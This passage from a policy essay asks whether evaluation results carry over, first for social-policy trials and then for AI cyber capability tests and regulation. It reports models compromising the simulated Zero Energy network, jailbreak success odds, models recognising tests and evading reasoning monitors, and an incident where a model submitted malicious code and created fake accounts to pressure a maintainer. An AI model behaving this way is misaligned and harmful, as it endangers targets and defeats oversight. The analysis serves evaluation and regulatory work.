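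The reports saved electricity at all 111 sites, by between 0.50% and 2.63%, so a manager would have been wrong to reject them because they might not work locally. It would also have been wrong to budget for savings as large as those at the first ten sites.

Governments also choose promising places for their trials. Wang and Yang found that more than 80% of the Chinese policy experiments took place in areas that were richer than the rest. They attribute nearly half of this pattern to political incentives, such as local politicians' hopes of promotion. Local governments also spent almost 5% more on the policy area being tested during a trial, and the extra spending stopped when the policy went national. The trials therefore tested policies in richer places, with more money and more motivated officials than most of the country would have.

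The central government did not fully allow for this. Ministries were more likely to roll out a policy nationally if its test sites happened to receive unexpected income from land during the trial, even though that income had nothing to do with how good the policy was. After a rollout, areas that resembled the test sites benefited more than others. But Wang and Yang cite work that found little site-selection bias in cash-transfer and microcredit trials by the research organisations J-PAL and IPA, so it helps to check how researchers chose their sites before assuming a trial is biased.

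### A different implementer

Several trials in poorer countries had found that contract teachers, whom schools hire on fixed terms for less than a civil servant's salary, improved pupils' test scores at low cost. In 2009 the Kenyan government announced that it would fund such teachers. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) used a pilot of the programme to test whether the government could match a charity's results. Of 192 state primary schools, 64 got a contract teacher through the Ministry of Education, 64 through the charity World Vision, and 64 got none. The contracts and the timetable were the same in both programmes. World Vision's teachers raised test scores by 0.18 standard deviations, but the government's had no detectable effect.

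The teachers' characteristics explain little of the gap. The government's schools received fewer monitoring visits and its teachers were paid later, but only the late pay was clearly associated with weaker results. Politics may also have mattered. In October 2010, four months after the pilot started, the ministry hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country under outside political pressure. The national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for them. Bold and colleagues think these events led the government's teachers to doubt that keeping their jobs depended on performance, but they consider the evidence tentative.

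Both programmes ran during the same dispute, so the trial is a fair comparison of the two implementers. But it doesn't show that the government would have failed with only a few thousand teachers and no angry union.

Because it expanded the programme early, the ministry also gave up most of what the pilot could have taught it. The largest gains, about 0.4 standard deviations, came where teachers had higher pay and parents' committees were trained to oversee them. Only 16 schools had this combination, so the estimate is rough. The national programme did not adopt the contract features that had worked best, even those that had worked under government management.

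The pattern in Kenya seems to hold more widely. *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) compared results across many development programmes and found smaller effects when governments ran them than when charities or academics did, even after allowing for sample size. Charities may choose easier problems or places, which could explain some of the difference, but Bold and colleagues' random assignment rules out that explanation in Kenya.

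### When everyone gets the policy

In the late 1980s, Tennessee's STAR trial randomly assigned pupils in 79 schools to small classes of 13 to 17 or ordinary ones of 22 to 25, from kindergarten to third grade. Pupils in the small classes scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher. In 1996 California started paying school districts to cut classes in the same grades from around 30 pupils to 20. It offered the money to every district at once, and nearly all had taken it within a few years.

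Tennessee's trial covered 79 schools and needed few extra teachers, so the state could find them without lowering its standards. California needed tens of thousands, and the share of teachers in these grades without full credentials rose from about 2% to more than 12% within a few years. Experienced teachers could also move to new posts in better-off districts, which left schools in poor areas with more beginners. Economists call such changes general equilibrium effects, where a large-scale policy alters wages, prices or the supply of staff that a small trial barely affects.

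Jepsen and Rivkin (2009), in *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement*, found that smaller classes raised test scores in California, but that the increase in inexperienced and uncertified teachers reduced the benefit, especially in schools with many poor and minority pupils. The STAR result held in that smaller classes helped, but it provided no evidence about the quality of the teachers California would have to hire. California's new classes were also larger than Tennessee's small ones, so some of the shortfall may not have been due to scale.

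California could have predicted the teacher shortage by counting the teachers it would need. It could also have started in some districts instead of everywhere at once, which would have slowed the hiring and left other districts to compare them with in an evaluation.

### Stopping or redesigning

When a policy fails at scale, several conditions have usually changed at once. In northern Bangladesh, where farm work is scarce between planting and harvest, researchers offered labourers small grants or loans to seek work elsewhere. IGC's *Encouraging seasonal migration to mitigate the consequences of a seasonal famine* reports that households with the subsidy were 61% more likely to send a migrant. Migrants' households consumed an extra 550 to 700 calories per person per day. After a successful repeat in 2014, the charity Evidence Action turned the idea into a programme called No Lean Season.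 Evidence Action's *Exited Programs* describes the programme's loan as roughly $20. In 2017 the charity and a local partner expanded the programme to almost 700 villages.

A randomised trial of the expanded programme found that it did not increase migration, and so did not raise incomes or food consumption. The result led Evidence Action to stop raising money for the programme. It suspected poor implementation, so it changed the design and began another trial in 2018. In February 2019, it heard allegations that its local partner had tried to bribe an official. Investigators could not confirm them, but Evidence Action ended the partnership. According to *We’re Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program*, finding a new partner and rebuilding could have taken one or two years, and the charity thought it could do more good elsewhere. It closed the programme before the 2018 trial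 was complete.

Evidence Action explicitly declined to conclude from No Lean Season that the original finding didn't hold up, although people often cite the program as proof of this. *Conditional Subsidies for Seasonal Labor Migration in Northern Bangladesh*, a review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, reports mixed trial results on whether a small subsidy leads more people to migrate. Where it does, the review finds moderately strong evidence that the migrants' households earn and consume more. The problem therefore seems to be the loan offer, which a better design might have fixed, rather than the benefit of migrating.

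The Indian charity Pratham had more time to find the weak points in its approach, now called Teaching at the Right Level. The approach groups children by what they can do instead of by age and teaches them basic reading and arithmetic. *From Proof of Concept to Scalable Policies* (Banerjee, Banerji and colleagues, 2017) describes more than a decade of trials. An early version in two cities, with tutors from the local community, worked well. In rural Uttar Pradesh, volunteers' reading classes helped the children who attended, but few of the children who needed help came.

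Pratham then tried working through government teachers. Training and materials alone made little difference during the school year, but in Bihar government teachers got good results with the same methods at a summer camp. This suggested that the teachers could use the methods but went back to the official curriculum in term time. In Haryana, the next version set aside an hour of the school day for the methods, and government supervisors monitored it. Language scores rose by about 0.15 standard deviations, but maths scores did not improve. In Uttar Pradesh, where the state system was weaker, Pratham's own staff ran short, intensive camps in the schools, and scores rose by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations.

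If researchers keep trying new versions, one of them will eventually look good by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain effects as large as those in Uttar Pradesh, and each redesign addressed a problem found in an earlier trial. But a government that copies the method without the protected hour and the supervision would repeat the versions that failed.

### How much one trial can predict

Suppose a trial finds that a programme raises school attendance by 8 percentage points, with a standard error (σₛ) of 2. Zero is four standard errors below this estimate, so the chance that the programme lowered attendance where it was tested is about 3 in 100,000. The chance could be higher in another town, because the programme's effect may differ there.

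But suppose the true effect also varies between places, with a standard deviation (τ) of 6 points. If officials know nothing else about the average effect, their best guess for a new town is still 8 points, but the variance around that guess is

σₛ² + τ² + τ² = 2² + 6² + 6² = 76

The first term is the trial's own error. One τ² is there because the programme's effect in the trial town may have been above or below average, and the other because its effect in the new town may be too. The standard deviation is √76, or about 8.7 points, so zero is now only 0.92 standard deviations below the best guess. If effects follow a normal distribution, the chance that the programme does harm in the new town is about 18%.

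| Evidence | Variation between places (τ) | Chance of a negative effect in a new place |
|---|---|---|
| One trial, standard error 2 | 0 | 0.003% |
| One trial, standard error 2 | 3.2 | 5% |
| One trial, standard error 2 | 5.6 | 16% |
| One trial, standard error 2 | 6 | 18% |
| One enormous trial, standard error near 0 | 6 | 17% |
| Five trials averaging 8, standard error 2 each | 6 | 11% |

A much larger trial in the same town would barely reduce the risk, but trials in four more towns would cut it by more than a third. Prior knowledge can matter as much. If similar programmes led officials to expect an average effect of about 2 points, with a standard deviation of 4, their best estimate of the effect in the new town would fall to 3.7 points and the chance of harm would rise to nearly 30%.

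The size of τ depends on the policy. In a 2019 presentation, Vivalt estimated it for programmes that pay families to send their children to school. Her figures imply a standard deviation of about 3.2 percentage points for enrolment, based on 36 results, and 5.6 points for attendance, based on only eight. The 6 points in the example are therefore a little pessimistic for attendance and too pessimistic for enrolment. For Opower's reports, the standard deviation of the true effects was roughly a third of the average effect, compared with three-quarters of the measured effect in the example. It is therefore not surprising that no site had a negative result.

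Most programmes are less predictable. Collins's *Generalisability* summarises Vivalt's published results from 635 papers on 20 kinds of development programme. Predicting the direction of one study's effect from a similar study is right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A simple prediction of the effect's size is typically off by about 249%.

These figures overstate the risk for a policymaker who wants to copy a specific programme. When the average effect is close to zero, as it is for many financial programmes, the sign is hard to predict, but a wrong prediction may do little harm. The studies also differ in more than location. *Sign congruence, external validity, and replication* argues that two studies must have essentially the same design before comparing their results is informative about external validity. Some of the variation that Vivalt measured must come from differences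 in the programmes and in how they were studied, and a faithful copy would avoid part of that variation.

Still, reported standard errors are too small for forecasting the results of other studies. In *Uncertainty in Empirical Economics*, Schorfheide and You (2025) used some studies to predict the results of others within each of three groups: psychology experiments, microcredit trials and the nudges that DellaVigna and Linos had collected. In all three, the new results fell outside the predicted range too often unless the researchers assumed that the true effects differed between studies. Schorfheide and You advise readers to mentally enlarge the reported standard errors.

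### When doubt is a good reason for doing nothing

An 18% chance of harm doesn't by itself justify inaction, since there is also an 82% chance of a benefit and the expected gain is 8 points. It matters more how serious a mistake would be and whether officials could undo it. A city can stop sending a letter next month, but California could not easily have dismissed thousands of new teachers and merged their classes again.

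A sound objection also identifies a difference that could plausibly change the effect. If the ministry will be managing the teachers and often pays them late, officials have a good reason to doubt that a charity's results will hold, and they can check whether it does pay late. "Our town is different" is a weak objection because it is true of every town and doesn't identify a difference that would matter. The US cities mostly had no sound objection of this kind, because they had run the trials with their own staff and residents.

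Where a local test is feasible, doubt about whether a result will hold there is usually a better reason to run one than to do nothing. In the example, a local trial with a quarter as many people as the original would have a standard error of about 4 points instead of 2. It should still get 76 / (76 + 16), or about 83%, of the weight in the officials' new estimate, by the weighting formula given earlier. A small local trial can therefore be more useful to officials than a large one elsewhere. An official who raises doubts about evidence from elsewhere but refuses a cheap local test probably has another reason for refusing.

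Bad results from elsewhere should be doubted as much as good ones. If a trial elsewhere found no effect, with the same standard error and the same variation between places, the policy would still have an 18% chance of raising attendance here by more than 8 points. The officials who kept D.A.R.E. because they thought their own programme was better than average were relying on this kind of variation. Their argument has some merit, but anyone who accepts it must also accept that a programme that worked elsewhere may fail in their own area.

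Vivalt and Coville's respondents gave extra weight to good news, which suggests that many people don't doubt results evenly. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Eva Vivalt’s research suggests social science findings don’t generalize*, Vivalt gave the example of someone who expects a gain of 3 points. They accept a result of 5, but if the result is 1, they settle on 2. Governments can also doubt welcome results too little, as Kenya and California did when they expanded popular policies before finding out whether the trial conditions would hold.

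A single refusal rarely shows which kind of doubt an official has. Their record may show it, if they have cited favourable studies from places that differ from their own area at least as much as the places they now dismiss. As with the D.A.R.E. districts, it would be more reliable to ask officials in advance. Here the question would be which differences between the trial sites and their own area would lead them to discount the result, and by how much. They could still reject an unwelcome finding, but only for a reason that would also have applied to a welcome one.

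## What an AI capability result shows about real-world danger

Officials who receive an AI capability evaluation also have to ask whether the result would hold outside the test. They have to infer more than a manager with the results of a city trial does. A trial of a reminder letter measures the outcome the city wants, such as the share of people who pay. When a model succeeds in a test, several other conditions still have to hold before anyone is harmed.

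### From a test score to harm

Suppose a model breaks into a practice computer network. This ability leads to harm only if the model could also break into real networks, and if somebody uses it for that or the model does it on its own initiative. The developer's safeguards must also fail, and the target's defences must not stop the attack. A rough way to combine these conditions is

damaging attacks = attempts × A × B × C

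where A is the share of attempts that get past the safeguards, B is the share of those in which the model is able to break into the real network, and C is the share of those that defenders fail to stop. Multiplying by the average damage gives the expected harm.

Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers make 1,000 attempts a year to use a model. If 10% get past its safeguards, 50% of those lead to a break-in, and 20% of break-ins do damage, there are 10 damaging attacks. A new model that can always break in would double that to 20. But removing the old model's safeguards would raise it to 100, and so would a tenfold rise in attempts. A capability test mainly measures how well the model can break in, so even a perfect score may matter less than a change in one of the other figures. The exception is a task that earlier models couldn't do at all, because the harm was then zero whatever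 the other figures were.

The conditions also affect each other. A more capable model will probably attract more attempts, and people who can get past safeguards may be better than average at the rest of an attack. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying what nobody has measured than for forecasting the number of attacks.

### What each kind of test measures

| Kind of test | What it helps to establish | What it mostly leaves out |
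|---|---|---|
| Question sets and short puzzles | The model has the knowledge or a single skill | Long chains of steps |
| Simulated networks | The model can carry out a whole attack in a controlled setting | Real users and defenders |
| Studies of help to novices | People without expertise achieve more with the model | How many people would try |
| Open-ended real tasks | The ability survives real-world complications | Typical success rates |

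Question sets are easy to repeat, but they bear only on the first step. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) started with chat-based questions and moved on to "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which a model exploits a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. But the puzzles test skills in isolation, whereas real attacks link dozens of steps across many machines. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, gave this as one reason for building simulated networks, known as cyber ranges. The puzzles also showed little about how defenders would monitor an attack.

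Studies that test how much a model helps novices are the evaluations most similar to policy trials. Researchers randomly assign some participants to use the model and others to use only ordinary tools, such as a search engine. Comparing the two groups shows how much the model adds to what people could do without it. The comparison is weaker evidence about skilled attackers, who may gain more or less than novices.

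Open-ended real tasks give the most direct evidence of whether test results carry over to the real world. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded after one avoidable human intervention, but it invented a phone number for the review form. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks using models to look for faults in a staging copy of its own research platform. The models found a previously unknown fault that let attackers impersonate other users. But one success shows only that something is possible, and people often help the agent past obstacles, so it can be hard to say how much the agent did alone.

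These tests don't normally measure safeguards, so developers test those separately. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber "jailbreak" tests, which try to trick a model into giving forbidden help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but attackers can try again. If each try had an independent 8.5% chance of success, eight tries would give an attacker about an even chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the tries aren't independent, and OpenAI can restrict a suspicious account, so the real chance could be much lower.

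### The Zero Energy test

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results from the institute's hardest cyber range so far. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra, also from OpenAI, did so in 11, and an unrelated technical fault cut short its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The target in Zero Energy is the simulated network of an invented company with valuable research. The security company SpecterOps helped AISI build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security agency, helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that watched individual machines for attacks. Unlike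 in earlier ranges, AISI did not plant a weak route for models to find.

The models started on a machine with ordinary hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no login credentials. AISI's only instruction was to recover the scrambled password of the research section's main administrator account. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

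GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that some coverage contrasted that time with the five months AISI needed to build the range. Building a range is a different task from attacking it, so a fair comparison would give human attackers the same task as the model.

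Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- AISI tested the models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use.
- The range had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intrusion and respond.
- A setup error in the router let the models fake connections from inside the network, so they could reach internal services without first breaking in through the outer machines.
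- AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for login secrets, because they didn't work well in the simulation.

The network was also small and entirely on the company's premises. Most real organisations use cloud services, which give an attacker more ways in but also a more complex system to navigate, so their absence could have made the test easier or harder. The models had no internet access, which probably made the test harder.

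### What a regulator can infer from it

A regulator can reasonably conclude that both Astra models can get from a foothold to administrator control of a small, carefully secured network without human help. It can also conclude that capability rose sharply between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. If all three models faced the same range, the setup error can't explain why only the newer two succeeded. At $168 a run, the cost would deter few attackers who had access to an unrestricted version.

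Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74% on this network (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). More runs would make the estimate for this network more precise but would provide little evidence about other networks, just as a larger trial in one town provides little evidence about the next town.

The result doesn't show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a company. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI then released the model with safeguards, and offers a version with fewer refusals only to approved security users. Because of the router error, the result also doesn't show that the models could get in from outside. Nor does it show that they could stay hidden from an active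 security team. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure doesn't show that it is safe, since AISI says it might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

The result is also relevant to a threshold, a capability level set in advance at which a developer has said it will act. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability "Critical", its top tier, if the model meets either of two conditions. The first is finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. The second is devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. AISI says its findings support the Critical rating, mainly under the second condition.

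Much then depends on what counts as hardened. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for developers and governments, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model achieved 100% in simulated network attacks, but the capabilities Irregular saw did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two evaluators may simply have set up their targets differently. In Irregular's evasion tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. The newer model was much better at breaking in, but apparently no better at hiding, which an undefended range does not test.

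Still, a regulator shouldn't assume that real security teams would catch an intruder. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that human testers from the US cyber security agency gained deep control of two real organisations, only one of which detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that an organisation with a security team can still miss an intruder.

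### Why results can mislead in both directions

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Its performance was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (chunks of text a model reads or writes), so a higher limit would probably have produced more successes. An attacker who made ten attempts, each with an independent 30% chance of success, would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

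A model can also fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the skill being tested. Mythos Preview did not complete a cyber range that tests attacks on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. Kapoor and colleagues point out that average scores can hide what a model can do once someone clears such obstacles. A city sending everyone a letter needs to know the letter's average effect, but for a dangerous capability the model's best performance matters more, because one successful attack can do a great deal of damage.

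Undefended test settings can overstate real-world danger. In The Last Ones, a model was not penalized for setting off alerts, so it could try noisy methods that might quickly get an attacker thrown off a real network. Scores on fixed benchmarks can also be inflated, because developers can train models on similar tasks and the answers can leak into training data. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, gives the model's score as 39% on a version rebuilt using flaws from the previous three months. The older flaws may have been in the model's training data, or the new ones may be harder.

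Published effects from policy trials mostly shrink when governments expand a programme, so officials know the usual direction of the error. They have no such rule for a capability score, because the same result can both underestimate what the model could do and overestimate the damage it would cause. AISI calls the Zero Energy result "a floor, not a ceiling". That is right about the models' ability, but the result is not a minimum estimate of harm, because safeguards and defenders could still stop most attacks.

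### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. It might deliberately fail at a task it could do, or behave better than it would in ordinary use, so failures and good behaviour are harder to interpret than successes. For example, a model that fails to break into a network may be hiding its ability, but twelve successful break-ins would show that it has the ability.

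OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports that the model showed more signs of recognizing that it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A developer that relies on good behaviour in tests or on reading the model's reasoning therefore has weaker evidence than it would have had for an earlier model.

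In July 2026, during an AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. When AISI later replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). The lower attack rate alone doesn't show whether the models had become better behaved or better at recognizing the test.

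Awareness of being tested could also make a model look more dangerous than it is, if it attacks only because it believes the target isn't real. AISI checked this by telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, and the attack rate did not fall. This is evidence that the model wasn't attacking only because it believed the target was fake, although it may not have believed what it was told.

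These results bear on whether a model would cause harm on its own initiative, which Zero Energy could not test because AISI had told the models to attack. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations in summer 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. These incidents are good evidence that hacking skills carry over from tests to real systems, but weaker evidence about initiative, because a model in a security evaluation is usually told to attack something.

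### How quickly a result ages

A trial of a letter can stay useful for years because neither the letter nor its readers change much. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy and expected it to stay useful much longer than it did, but two models solved it the first time AISI used it. A model had first completed the much easier Last Ones only in April. The median cost of a successful run fell by 61% from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra.

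Reports of failure go out of date faster than reports of success. A report that no model can do something may be wrong within months, and even an unchanged model can improve with better tools or a larger budget. A success remains good evidence of what the model can do, but it may matter less in practice as organisations fix their software. The security updates on Zero Energy's systems all dated from before September 2026. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in October alone.

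Safeguards on closed models also go out of date, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, eventually catch up. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found open-weight models about four months behind the leading closed models on narrow cyber tasks and about seven months behind on ranges. If the seven-month gap held, an open model could match GPT-6.2 Astra on ranges by about the middle of 2027, and an attacker could use it without facing OpenAI's refusals. This date is a rough guess, because the range figure comes from few scenarios and AISI cautioned in an earlier report that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the most recent jumps.

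### What would make a result carry over

Separate teams could test the same model with different tools, prompts and budgets. If every team fails and extra spending has stopped improving results, the failure is more likely to reflect a real limit of the model. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting success rates for a given budget, which would also let a regulator see whether performance was still rising when the budget ran out.

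Defended ranges would help measure the last condition in the chain. In April, the AI Security Institute (AISI) planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, but Zero Energy had no real-time incident response. If a version included a security team, evaluators could record how often and how quickly the team caught the model. Testing human attackers on the same range would show whether the model was harder to stop than they were. In the next version of Zero Energy, AISI plans to test models that start outside the network separately from those that already have a foothold in it, which should remove the ambiguity caused by the router error.

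Repeating the test after release would show how well the safeguards work in practice. The testers would use the public version and try to get around its refusals and monitoring. They would need to repeat the test as new tools and jailbreaks appeared, since a pre-release result can't cover them.

Real incidents are the most important check, because they reflect every condition at once. As late as 3 November 2026, British officials had seen many more software flaws discovered but no matching rise in their exploitation. Three weeks later, the National Cyber Security Centre reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers mostly used freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to models, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

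So far, AI seems to have increased harm mainly by making familiar attacks cheaper and faster, which Zero Energy was not designed to measure. This fits the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), which forecasts that AI will increase the speed and scale of attacks more than it changes attackers' goals. This pattern doesn't show that the Astra result was a false alarm, because GPT-6.2 Astra had been public for only a week when the NCSC reported the rise, and victims may not discover a skilled intrusion for months.

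Nobody yet has a good method for converting test scores into forecasts of incidents. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what the field most needed. Frameworks linking AI capabilities to their effects on security and society were on the list of priorities, but not among the ten that participants rated most important. Evaluators could start by recording, with each test result, which kinds of incident should become more common if the result carries over to the real world, and by when. Investigators could then check whether those incidents happened and whether AI contributed to them.

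## Whether lessons from policy trials carry over to AI regulators

A regulator can read a capability result correctly and still do nothing about it. Policy trials give some reason to expect this, but a city department that collects fines is not much like an agency that oversees AI developers. The argument for applying the same lessons to both has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A test result changes what an agency does mainly where an existing routine can carry the change.
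2. The causes are general features of public agencies, such as scarce staff time and leaders with other priorities.
3. The agencies that receive AI capability results share those features.
4. Therefore, most AI capability results will change little unless a procedure for acting on them already exists.

The argument depends on all three premises being true. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true would be about 51%.

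### Objections to the premises

The first premise depends heavily on one study of US cities, in which only 21 trials changed an existing letter. DellaVigna and colleagues say they know of no other study that compares how much effect size and inertia influence adoption. The USAID portfolio and Peru's text messages also support the premise, but they don't make it much more certain.

Regulators may also face a different task from the cities. Adopting a letter meant sending it repeatedly, which is why a routine mattered so much. A regulator might only need to act once, for example by ordering a developer to hold back a model, just as some school districts dropped D.A.R.E. with a single decision. But someone still needs the authority to give such an order, the willingness to defend it and the time to check that the developer obeys. Developers also release new models every few months, so a regulator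 without a routine has to start again each time. The premise is therefore more convincing for consistent responses than for a first response.

The second premise looks weaker if the city officials were right that they most needed priority from decision-makers, because AI may already have that in some governments. However, the Dominican education ministry ordered its schools to show the videos, and most schools sent no proof that they had done so. Kenya's government cared enough about contract teachers to hire 18,000 of them before its own pilot was over. Political priority can get a policy started, but the policy may not follow the evidence or reach the people who have to carry it out.

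The third premise seems right about AI safety institutes without regulatory powers, but more doubtful about security agencies, which have powers of their own. One could object that governments set up the institutes specifically to deal with test results, and *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes evaluations as the core of what the first ones did. But this gives them a routine for testing models, not for acting on the results. Like the Behavioural Insights Team, which ran the city trials, an institute without regulatory powers has to leave the decision to somebody else.

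### How AI results differ from trial results

Unlike a policy trial, a capability evaluation measures a hazard without testing any response to it. A regulator that learns that a model can break into networks would still have to decide whether to ask for stronger safeguards, limit who can use the model, warn likely targets or wait.

In the adoption model described earlier, an agency acts when m₁ > C₁ + C₂. For a letter, C₂ is the small effort of settling the wording, but for a dangerous capability it includes designing a response and defending it against the developer's objections. The expected benefit, m₁, is also much less certain, because it depends on how well the response would work. Gekker and colleagues note that even when a security fix exists, its cost and a lack of organisational capacity can delay or prevent its use.

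Higher stakes weaken the argument because they can make m₁ very large. An extra two points on the payment rate may not be worth much of a manager's time, but preventing a serious attack could justify creating a new procedure. Acting also becomes harder, since holding back a popular model hurts its developer and its customers, and both will complain. Public alarm can help a government overcome that opposition. So the argument is less reliable for the most frightening results than for ordinary ones.

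A more serious objection is that security agencies can act quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes a US executive order of June 2026 that set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities. If a model meets the classified threshold, the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access before they first release it to selected partners. The White House also restricted Anthropic's models through export controls in mid-2026. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes licensing AI, the White House acted on verbal evidence and reported no expert-led evaluation.

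Governments can therefore act within weeks, and the conclusion is too strong if it implies otherwise. But export controls were an existing power, as we would expect from the first premise. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a test result changed the decision or officials had already made up their minds. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists notes that no outsider can catch a mistake.

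The few companies that build the most capable models can also act on a result without any government, so the argument applies only to government decisions, as intended. But this doesn't show that results change decisions without a procedure. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading developers have tied their own release decisions to capability thresholds, which are procedures for acting on results. Their weakness is that a company can usually change a threshold it wrote itself.

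Evaluators' dependence on developers strengthens the argument. Dave and colleagues warn of conflicts of interest when evaluators take money from the companies they test, or sell them other services. An evaluator who needs access to the next model also has a reason to avoid tests that the developer dislikes. A group of independent evaluators has proposed minimum conditions for such work, covering access to models, pay that depends on the result, and when evaluators should withdraw. The US cities had to agree to their trials too, but a disappointing letter did them little harm, whereas a bad capability result could stop a developer from launching a product. Some of the most important results may therefore never reach a regulator.

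### What drug approval needed

Capability evaluations are more like the tests a firm runs to get a product approved than like trials of reminder letters. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a system in which a firm must test a product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may take that step. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for new medicines. Inertia works in the opposite direction from the city trials, because a new drug stays off the market until officials approve it. The firm therefore has a strong reason to make sure that they read the evidence.

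The veto matters because firms have less reason to complete the studies a regulator wants once their drug is approved. Regulators often ask for further studies after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that firms had completed only 26 of 85 such commitments five years later.

The FDA got its powers in stages, mostly after disasters. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine containing a chemical used in antifreeze. The company had checked only the medicine's flavour, appearance and smell, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (2024) reports that Congress had favoured drug safety legislation for some time but passed it only the following year. The 1938 law made firms submit evidence of safety, but gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse a drug. After thalidomide caused birth defects, mainly outside the United States, Congress extended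 this to 180 days and required trials to test whether drugs worked.

The approval system also relied on conditions largely unrelated to disasters. A drug is an identifiable product, and regulators generally know which firms are developing one and can see when a trial is taking place. They also know most of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and have established ways to measure them.

Carpenter and Ezell argue that the most advanced AI models don't yet meet these conditions well. Users can alter a model or connect it to new tools after it has passed a test, so it is less clear which product the regulator approved. Many possible harms are also unfamiliar, and a required test covers only what somebody thought to include. The stress tests that banks went through before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell think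 approval is still possible for AI, since better tests and new institutions could close some of the gaps.

It might also be a mistake to wait for good tests before giving AI regulators the power to refuse approval. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that we knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Companies produced much of the evidence that the drug regulator now relies on because it could refuse to approve their products.

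### What crash testing needed

Car safety developed in a different order. In 1970 the US road safety agency ordered car makers to fit restraints that protect people without any action on their part, in practice airbags. To comply, a car had to keep the forces on a test dummy below set limits in crashes such as hitting a barrier at 30 miles per hour. Several manufacturers challenged the rule in a federal appeals court.

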